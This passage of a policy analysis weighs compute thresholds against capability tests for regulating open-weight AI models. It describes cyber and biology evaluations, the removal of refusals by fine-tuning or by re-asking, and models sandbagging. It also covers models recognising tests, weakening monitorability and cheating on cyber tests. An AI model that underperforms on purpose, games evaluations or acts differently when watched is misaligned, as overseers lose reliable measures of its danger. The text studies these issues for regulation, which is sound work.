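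### Low-compute models up to 2026

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, on which about 8 points separate OpenAI's GPT-5 from its GPT-5.5. Its data from May 2026 include several models that matched or beat others trained with much more compute. The ranges in brackets show the uncertainty in each score:

| Lower-compute model | Compute (FLOP) | Index score | Earlier model | Compute (FLOP) | Index score | Ratio of compute |
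|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (Google, March 2025) | 2.3 × 10^24, confident | 131.1 (127.5–136.6) | Llama 3.1-405B (Meta, July 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25, confident | 129.1 (126.5–133.6) | 17 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI, January 2026) | 5.8 × 10^24, likely | 148.2 (145.1–154.6) | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, February 2025) | 3.8 × 10^26, likely | 137.7 (135.1–142.7) | 66 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI, January 2026) | 5.8 × 10^24, likely | 148.2 (145.1–154.6) | Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | 5.0 × 10^26, speculative | 147.4 (144.4–154.3) | 86 |

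The compute figures are most reliable for the comparison of Gemma with Llama, because both developers published enough detail to calculate them. The European threshold of 10^25 falls between the two figures, even though the models perform about equally well.

Kimi K2.5 is the stronger case against the American threshold. Its score is clearly higher than GPT-4.5's, since the ranges do not overlap. Kimi would be above 10^26 FLOP only if Epoch AI's estimate were too low by a factor of 17, and GPT-4.5 would be below it only if its estimate were nearly four times too high. The comparison with Grok 4 has the largest ratio but the weakest evidence, because a speculative estimate can be wrong by a factor of thirty. Epoch AI's estimates also change. Its earlier list put Claude Opus 4 just above 10^26 FLOP, but its newer data give no figure for that model.

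The index probably overstates Kimi's capabilities somewhat. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. *How far behind are open models* found that open models trail closed ones by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and by 4 to 6 months on public ones. A challenger would have a stronger argument using the comparison with GPT-4.5, because Kimi's lead of more than 10 points allows for some inflation in its score.

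Scores do not show how a developer saved compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists three ways to save it: developing better methods, copying innovations from leading companies, and using those companies' models, for example to generate training data. Kimi K2.5's efficiency may come from any combination of these.

A defender of the threshold can reply that Kimi matched models from the previous year, not the best of its own time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released a month earlier, scored 153.7. The newest closed models probably use even more compute. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a rough guess of 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos. On this view, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP still covers the models where new dangers first appear. This argument supports a law aimed at unknown future risks, but not one meant to stop a known danger from spreading.

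### Post-training and compute at the time of use

Most laws that count training compute include post-training but weight every operation equally. DeepSeek made R1 by further training the base model behind its earlier chatbot, V3. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and R1 took 3.5 × 10^24, about 6% more. R1 scored 139.9 on the capabilities index, compared with 133.1 for V3, and 79.8% on AIME, about double V3's 39.2%. According to the scaling laws, using 6% more compute on ordinary pre-training would have made almost no difference.

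Epoch AI describes a similar jump at OpenAI. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, and o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it, scored 77%. The extra training for o1 probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, although OpenAI has not confirmed either compute figure. Some of the improvement came from letting o1 generate more text before answering.

The usual count also leaves out some of the compute developers use in post-training. Developers often train a separate reward model to score the main model's answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that training and running reward models can take substantial compute and strongly affects what the main model learns.

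After training, a user can get better results by spending more compute on each question, either by letting the model reason for longer or by having it answer many times and taking the most common answer. When Guo and colleagues took the most common of 64 answers, the 32-billion-weight student's AIME score rose from 72.6% to 83.3%. GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, improved only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Extra compute at the time of use therefore adds most to models that are already good at the task.

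Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviews the European threshold, the revoked American order and emerging British practice, and finds that none of them covers the compute used to run a model. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers once might need only 10^24 in one that samples and reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, and the GPT-4o result shows that more compute at use cannot always replace training compute. Like Heim and Koessler, Ansari would still use training compute as a first filter.

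The software around a model also affects what it can do. Epoch AI's example is Claude Code, which makes a Claude model much better at programming by giving it access to files and other tools, with no further training. A company that runs its own model can limit how much users spend and which tools they connect, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights. The hazard of an open-weight model therefore depends partly on its users' budgets.

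### How far open-weight models trail on cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed models on one dangerous task, cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the best recent open-weight models performed like the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in AISI's tests of models from January to September 2025.

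AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a software vulnerability or breaking weak cryptography, at four levels of difficulty from technical non-expert to expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

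The second kind was a simulated attack on a whole network. One network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and takes 32 steps to compromise. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this. AISI generally ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the leaders in cyber capability even at release. AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

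Of the models compared here, V4-Pro comes closest to being a hazardous model that a compute threshold would miss. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the American threshold and just under the European one. Its safeguards led it to refuse only a few tasks, and AISI got past those refusals by asking again. On tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Epoch AI has no compute figure for Opus 4.5, so nobody outside Anthropic knows how much more compute it took to train.

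AISI's estimate could err in either direction. The testers did not tune their setup to each open model, so they may have slightly underestimated what skilled users could do. But the simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI also warns that its results do not predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jump in cyber capability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

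Later evidence suggests a similar or slightly longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026 and lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cyber tasks. The same page reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. This is more direct evidence of hazard than a benchmark score, although it comes from researchers who knew how to direct the model.

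Epoch AI found that, between January and May 2026, the best open models lagged the best closed models in general capability by an average of four months. For each day in that period, it measured the lag from the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than the best open model available that day. The lag grows to six months if the open model must score higher than the closed one. Epoch AI notes that companies do not always release their strongest models, so the true gap may be larger.

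A lag of about half a year supports arguments on both sides about whether a threshold is narrowly tailored. A threshold that stopped the publication of a large model would delay the spread of its capabilities, and AISI argues that such a delay gives defenders time to prepare. But if smaller open models reach the same level within months, continuing to restrict the larger model after that would burden its developer and do little to protect the public.

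### Biological models

Models trained on genetic sequences need much less compute than general language models. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, published the weights of Evo 2 in February 2025 with Nvidia and several universities. The largest version has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. The 6 × N × D formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 1/45 of the 10^26 threshold. But Evo 2 would have been well above the 10^23 threshold that President Biden's revoked order set for biological models.

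There is evidence that such models are hazardous, but it is indirect. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues (2025) used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 worked in the laboratory. These viruses cannot infect people. The researchers started from a small, very well-studied virus, gave the models extra training on its relatives, and had the expertise to build and test the results.

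Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data to reduce the risk of misuse. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested how well this protection holds once anyone can modify the weights. They trained Evo 2 further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, which made it better at predicting sequences from human viruses it had not seen. It could also identify mutations that help the virus that causes COVID-19 evade immunity, but only slightly better than chance (it scored 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1).

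Neither study shows that Evo 2 would help someone make a dangerous human virus, and neither measured how much it would help a person without specialist training. A government could cite them to show that a 10^26 threshold misses a plausible source of danger. They would not justify a ban on every biological model above 10^23, since compute does not indicate whether a model was trained on data from human viruses. A rule based on training data might fit better, though Black's experiment suggests that it would also have to account for later changes to published weights.

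### Whether counting the teacher's compute would repair the threshold

A legislature could try to close the distillation gap by adding the compute used to train the teacher and generate its synthetic data to the student's total. The European Union already counts the compute for generating synthetic data. Epoch AI estimates that generating such data amounted to about a quarter of the pre-training compute for phi-4, a Microsoft model trained partly on text from GPT-4o.

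DeepSeek's student models would have stayed below both the American and European thresholds even if the compute used to train R1 and generate its samples had been counted. Generating text takes roughly 2 FLOP per active weight for each token. R1 uses 37 billion of its weights at a time, so the 4.3 billion tokens of samples would have taken about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, plus the compute for solutions DeepSeek discarded. Adding all of R1's training compute to that of the 32-billion-weight student gives about 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

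Counting a very large teacher's compute toward its student's total can make a rule cover harmless models. Suppose a developer distills a model trained with 10^27 FLOP into a tiny one that summarizes emails on a phone. The student would be far above the threshold, though it is almost certainly harmless. A law could assign the student only a share of the teacher's compute, but Epoch AI notes that researchers poorly understand how much each source of compute contributes to a model's capabilities. The legislature would therefore have little evidence for choosing the share.

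The figure is hardest to obtain when the teacher belongs to a rival. A developer that trains a student on GPT-5's answers knows how many tokens it collected, but not how many weights GPT-5 has or how much compute OpenAI used to train it. Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP is speculative, and the true number could be from about 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^27. The student might be far below or far above the American threshold. Only OpenAI could say which, and it may not know that the student exists. If the developer broke OpenAI's terms to collect the answers, it also has a reason to hide where they came from.

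Sometimes nobody knows how much compute went into the models that a new model learned from. Guo and colleagues report that they trained R1's base model only on ordinary web pages and electronic books, with no deliberately added synthetic data, but that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. DeepSeek has an interest in calling this accidental, but any developer that collects text from the web now faces the same problem. The models that generated the text may themselves have learned from other models, and no record links a paragraph on a web page to the compute used to train them.

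It is also unclear which compute a rule should count. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that companies use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs, such as experiments. Those experiments also improve the final model, so a rule that excluded them would miss part of what produced the model's abilities. Including them could mean counting the same experiment toward every model a company makes.

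Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes a company that trains a large teacher model, never offers it in Europe, and sells only a student model that took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. As Harned notes, European regulators could still designate the student based on benchmarks, so a capability trigger backs up the compute threshold.

A narrower American rule could count a teacher model's training compute only if the developer trained the teacher itself. Meta, for instance, would know the figure for Behemoth, the large model from which it distilled smaller Llama 4 models. Developers could then still tell in advance whether the law applies. But the law could cover one of two identical students and not the other because one developer trained its own teacher and the other used a competitor's, which doesn't affect what either student could help someone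 do.

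## Experiments on whether capability tests understate what a model can do

With a capability trigger, nobody has to count a teacher model's compute. But if testers elicit less capability from a model than later users could (the elicitation gap), a hazardous model may score below the legal cutoff, and its developer could publish the weights.

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Testers first choose tasks that stand in for parts of an attack. In cybersecurity they often use capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. In biology they mostly ask harmless questions that call for the same skills as dangerous work. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test for which scientists with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures that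 they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. They then introduced a mistake into a step and described the outcome, and the model had to work out what went wrong.

The testers also decide which tools the model gets. A cyber test usually provides a command line and lets the model run code, while a biology test may add a web browser or allow no tools. The software around the model, called a scaffold, passes back the result of each action so that the model can choose the next one.

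Every test has limits, usually on the number of tokens and attempts. Scoring is easiest when a program can check the result, such as when the model has to find a hidden string. For a long simulated attack, testers count the steps the model completed. Written answers about biology need a marking scheme, and testers often have another AI model apply it.

Finally, testers compare the score with what people can do. OpenAI had 12 experts answer 52 of its laboratory questions and used the 80th-percentile score as its reference level. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, bases its comparison on time instead. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it had people and AI agents attempt 170 tasks and recorded how long the successful people took. It then calculated each agent's time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. At an 80% success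 rate, the horizon is about five times shorter. A law against publishing models that can carry out an eight-hour attack would therefore have to specify how often the attack must succeed. AISI calls time horizons "inexact predictors" because models fail at some tasks that take people little time and easily finish others that people find hard.

### What better tools and larger budgets add

Researchers knew early on that a model could still be improved after training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed five kinds of improvement: tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and new training data. They estimated how much training compute would have to increase to produce the same gain as each technique. For most techniques the increase was more than fivefold, and for some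 more than twentyfold, although fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the models they covered are now old, but their result is a problem for both compute and capability triggers. A technique with a fivefold gain would make a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP perform on some tasks like one trained with 10^26. A compute threshold would miss this improvement, and so would a capability test if the testers didn't use the technique.

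The best recent measurements test the effect of token budgets, which limit how many tokens a model can use on a task. Until late 2025, testers had little reason to raise these budgets, because models given more time on a cyber task tended to lose track of what they had done. AISI and the security company Irregular then tried much larger budgets on models released before and during November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so an attacker could easily afford the extra tokens.

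AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the model would score about 17.5% with 10 million tokens and 23% with 20 million. If a law restricted any model that solves 20% of the tasks, the developer could publish the weights under the smaller budget but not under the larger one. A law that sets a cutoff without a token budget lets whoever runs the test choose the budget.

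Small token budgets distort time horizons even more. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' time horizon on short cyber tasks at an 80% success rate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Models need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. The larger budget also made the recent trend in time horizons about 60% steeper, so a legislature that relied on small-budget tests would underestimate how quickly models are improving.

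It is less clear how far this applies outside cybersecurity. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same scaffold and the same large budgets on five public benchmarks. Each model had ten runs at every task. In five of those runs, a program told it whether each answer was right. The gains below are averages across the models:

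| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
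| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points, on its own scale |

The two programming benchmarks gained little because their usual budgets are already large. The medical benchmark's usual budget is tiny, but a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an attack. The average for mathematics is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely.

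McFadyen and colleagues also reported results for ten models on AISI's short cyber tasks. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even this large budget was too small to show the most they could do. The researchers deliberately used simple methods, and a team that tuned its tools to each model might have gotten better results.

Letting models answer repeatedly raised their scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 25.2 points when they got automated feedback on whether they were right, and by 9.3 points when they didn't. Cyberattackers often find out quickly whether they have broken in, while someone growing a virus may wait days to learn that a step went wrong. I therefore expect tests run on small budgets to understate what models can do more in cybersecurity than in biology.

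A test can also be too easy to show how capable a model is. Once several models solve every task in it, testers can no longer tell which is the most dangerous. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR has added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

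Evaluators may run even a good test on the wrong version of a model. After AISI reported its first results for Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer version. AISI found that the newer version did better and was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. A release rule would have to require tests of the exact weights the developer plans to publish, or at least a new test after any further training.

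### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A developer cannot withdraw published weights, so a test before an open release has to cover what other people could later build from them, including tools that don't exist yet. It also has to allow for falling prices, since an attack that takes a billion tokens may cost too much for most criminals today but be affordable in two years.

Testers also have to switch off safeguards, as AISI did for closed models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both OpenAI models broke through AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

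Someone with the weights can also keep trying. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

In July 2026, before Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's cyber skills. Their assessment was explicitly preliminary (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten runs.

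If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, an attacker who ran it 20 times would have an 88% chance of completing the attack at least once. But one success in ten runs is weak evidence of the true rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25% to 45%, which puts the chance of at least one success in 20 runs between about 5% and nearly 100%. A regulator relying on such a test would need many more runs. Failed attempts against a real company might also alert its staff, so this calculation fits an attacker who practices on a private copy of the software better than one who attacks a live network.

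AISI planned to test Kimi K3 again once the weights were public, on the same basis as earlier open-weight models. Those results could help defenders prepare, but they would come too late to be used in applying a rule on release. The government would need access to the weights beforehand or have to rely on the developer's own tests.

A legislature also needs to decide how capable an attacker the test should assume. With enough money and data, someone could train almost any model to do something dangerous, so a rule based on a test with no limit on the attacker's resources would restrict harmless models. In those cases, the danger would come more from the attacker's own work than from the published weights. A rule would be better tailored if it specified the attacker's budget and skills and measured how much the weights would add to what that attacker could already do.

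### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried this approach in August 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues imagined attackers who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's training methods to build the most dangerous versions of the model they could, one for biology and one for cyberattacks. They did not release either version.

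They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, while its general abilities stayed about the same. They then trained the biology version on biology questions, giving it a web browser, and the cyber version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. They compared both versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 (with its refusals removed for the biology tests) and three open-weight models from Chinese companies.

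The released model scored zero on a set of long written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. The modified version scored above OpenAI's approximate expert baseline of 20%. The released model's score was therefore a misleading measure of the hazard, since it reflected refusals and showed almost nothing about the model's knowledge.

The modified version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. In further tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the modified version did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser.

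Training for cyberattacks made little difference. The model had not refused the cyber tasks in the first place, and most of its failures came from poor planning, such as wasting time on slow commands or stopping too early. No model, including o3, completed the simulated networks without hints. Other techniques added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them.

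These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group concluded that even the modified model did not reach the company's "High" level of danger.

The study is a good template for a release test, but it could have understated what the model can do. The training sets were fairly small and the tools basic. OpenAI had also filtered dangerous material out of the model's original training data, and the team did not test what would happen if an attacker put it back. Some evidence suggests that the filter made little difference. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained on about twice as much biology data, did no better on the biology tests than its general ability would predict.

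Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models in their comparison the same malicious training, so they probably underestimated what someone could already do with those models and overstated how much danger gpt-oss added. They also warn against judging a release only by how much danger it adds. A series of models could each be slightly more dangerous than the last and together reach a level that nobody would have approved in one step.

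OpenAI was testing its own product and wanted to release it, so a court might want an outside team to repeat the work. That would be expensive, and few small developers have OpenAI's training methods or a million dollars for each test. Requiring the full procedure for every model would also burden the developers of many harmless ones. A legislature could instead require it only for models that first do well on a cheaper test.

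The results are also more than a year old. Larger budgets helped gpt-oss little in 2025, but AISI found that newer models benefit much more from them, so a regulator should not assume that a 2026 model would gain as little.

### Deliberately low scores

Either a developer or a model could be responsible for a deliberately low score, and the remedies differ. Under a capability trigger, a developer that wants to publish its weights benefits from a low score. It can get one and still report the result accurately if it chooses a small budget, provides basic tools or stops looking for better prompts. A rule that specifies the budget and tools and lets outside testers repeat the work would make this harder. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the official test, and independent researchers might not discover this until after release, when it would be too late.

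A model might also underperform without its developer's knowledge. The early evidence came from artificial situations. In 2024 van der Weij and colleagues showed that language models could do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge while doing well on general ones. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind, in which a model answered the same questions correctly under one set of instructions and incorrectly under another. It also describes a later study in which a model did worse at mathematics after reading that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. These experiments show that models can hold back when the prompt gives them a reason to, but not how often they do so in ordinary tests.

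Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators could detect models that score below their real ability. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test. A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to identify the underperforming models and classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

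The evaluators did much better at recovering the hidden ability. When they trained the two underperforming models on a single correct answer from the test in question, both returned to full performance. Training on other tests did not work. The scores of some normal models also rose, so the team still struggled to identify which models were underperforming.

A regulator applying a capability trigger needs to know what the model can do and doesn't have to prove that anyone hid it. If a normal model also improves after one training example, an attacker with the weights could get the same improvement, so the regulator should use the higher score. A release test could therefore routinely include a short round of training on the test's own tasks.

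This remedy has been tried on very few models. Taylor and colleagues had only ten, including those from a practice round, and one team of evaluators, so they could not estimate a general detection rate. They also warn that a model trained to underperform on command may be easier to restore than one that underperforms as a result of its own reasoning. Their tests had clear right answers, and it would be harder to write one correct example of planning a months-long attack.

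Ordinary cybersecurity tests provide evidence against the idea that current models generally underperform deliberately. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked sometimes broke the rules of its cyber tests to reach a solution, which a model does when it is trying to succeed. Models could still hold back on other subjects, and the cheating raises a different doubt about the scores.

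Researchers may find it harder to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in future. In 2025 Taylor and colleagues thought that basic monitoring would probably catch current models that sandbagged. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A regulator that relied on reading a model's written reasoning to rule out sandbagging would have to keep checking that the method still worked.

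### Models that recognize tests

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure does not show that such a model would hide its dangerous capabilities.

An alignment evaluation examines what a model chooses to do, for example whether it uses a password it found but had no permission to use. Test recognition is a serious problem for these evaluations because the model may behave better when it suspects a test. A capability evaluation measures whether the model can do something at all, and a model that suspects a test might try just as hard, as most students do in an exam. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it.

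To find out whether a model scores lower on capability tests when it recognizes that it is being tested, researchers would need to give it equally difficult tasks with and without signs of a test and compare the results. The 96% figure cannot provide that comparison because it leaves only 4% of the cases as a control group, and those cases may differ from the others in ways that also affect performance.

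Anthropic's own audits come somewhat closer to measuring an effect. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings to judge whether recognizing a test had influenced a concrete choice. It judged that this had happened in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But these audits also concerned conduct rather than capability, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behavior changed or in which direction. Neither figure alone shows that capability tests understate what a model can do.

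### Tests that overstate what a model can do

Small budgets, weak tools, refusals and sandbagging lower a model's score and make a capability trigger underinclusive. Other faults raise the score, some by enough that the trigger would restrict harmless models.

Cheating is the most obvious way a test can overstate what a model can do. A model that looks up the answer to a hacking challenge has not shown that it can hack. AISI reviews transcripts by hand to remove such cases and believes none has inflated its published results. It also says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Asking the model is not a reliable check, because models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

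Simulated targets can also be easier than real ones. Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy has active defenders, and a setup error in Zero Energy gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Scoring can also overstate a model's ability. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of a model's answers was right, even if a later one was wrong. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks, especially the medical one. An expert might recognize the right answer among several, but a novice following laboratory instructions often could not.

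Models may also be better at tests than at the work the tests are meant to represent. METR's November 2026 update included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America. The modified gpt-oss showed a similar pattern in biology, where it beat the expert baseline on written questions but fell short of it on mistakes in laboratory procedures. Trials with human participants would be needed to test whether good answers help a novice in the laboratory.

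The claim that test faults mainly cause underinclusion is therefore better supported for cyberattacks than for biology. A cyber test is close to the real activity, the model can often see whether its attack worked, and scores were still rising at the largest compute budgets. In biology, removing refusals can raise a score greatly, so testing the public version may far understate what the model can do. But once refusals are removed, extra compute seems to add little, and a high score on written questions may exaggerate how much the model would help in a laboratory.

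A regulator worried that test scores are too low could lower the cutoff. In the invented example of 100 models, the capability test covered 9 models, 6 of them hazardous, and missed 4 other hazardous models. Suppose a lower cutoff covers 15 models, 8 of them hazardous. It misses only 2 hazardous models, but 7 of the 15 restricted models are harmless (47%, up from 33%).

Larger test budgets might catch the same two models while restricting fewer harmless ones than a lower cutoff would. AISI found that the gap between stronger and weaker models on cyber tasks widens as the budget grows, so a longer test should separate them more clearly. If a government lowered its cutoff without first trying a larger budget, a developer could argue that a better test would have restricted fewer models. The government would have trouble replying that the better test was too expensive, since a run costs about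 $10.

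## How developers and government institutes decide that a capability threshold is crossed

So far, developers have mostly decided for themselves whether a model's score on a capability test means that the model is dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a voluntary safety framework that describes dangerous capabilities and the protections the company plans to use once a model has them. A government drafting a capability trigger would probably start from these documents, as the academics who advised California's governor hoped.

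### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each type of danger. The table paraphrases these thresholds and those in the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework. The wording of OpenAI's biology threshold dates from April 2025.

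| Threshold | What the model has to be able to do | Undefined words |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | "significantly help", "serious potential" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind | "functionally substitute", "primary barrier" |
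| OpenAI, High (biology) | Give people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | "meaningful" |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general goal | "many", "hardened", "novel" |
| Google DeepMind, biology | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale | "severe" |
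| Google DeepMind, cyber | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale | "severe", "high impact" |

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the company tests its models for them and blocks many requests.

Two careful assessors could accept every test result for a model and still disagree about whether it crosses CB-1. Suppose the model raises a biology graduate's chance of making a working weapon from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. One assessor might call the tenfold increase significant, while the other might object that 999 in 1,000 attempts would still fail.

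Anthropic defines CB-2 more precisely in footnotes. The team might have millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programs, but it lacks experts of a kind that number in the hundreds worldwide. The weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The assessor compares what the team could do with the model to what it could do with only the best AI models of 2023. That fixed date stops the threshold from shifting as models improve. But it also means that a model can cross the threshold when people can already download equally capable ones, and a ban on publishing it would then achieve little.

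Even with these definitions, assessors could disagree about a model that designs a pathogen as well as a leading specialist but plans its release badly. One assessor would say that the model falls below the threshold, because the policy refers to the whole process from design to deployment. Another would say that the model crosses it, expecting a team with millions of dollars to handle the release itself.

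Google DeepMind's thresholds depend on expected harm, which is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage. An assessor therefore has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, a number the assessor cannot get from testing the model.

### Precautionary ratings in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model with what the company calls ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and stronger security against theft of the weights.

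Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 covers about ten kinds of test. Outside experts probed the model for dangerous knowledge. Other tests covered long virology tasks, questions about biological weapons, and ways of evading the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. In another test, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. None of these results showed that the model had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic activated the protections because it could not rule that out.

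The company's own rules made that answer more likely. Since October 2024 they had required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of relying on tests specified in advance. The company explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed often. A company can work this way, but if a legislature left the test open, people would object that the law was vague.

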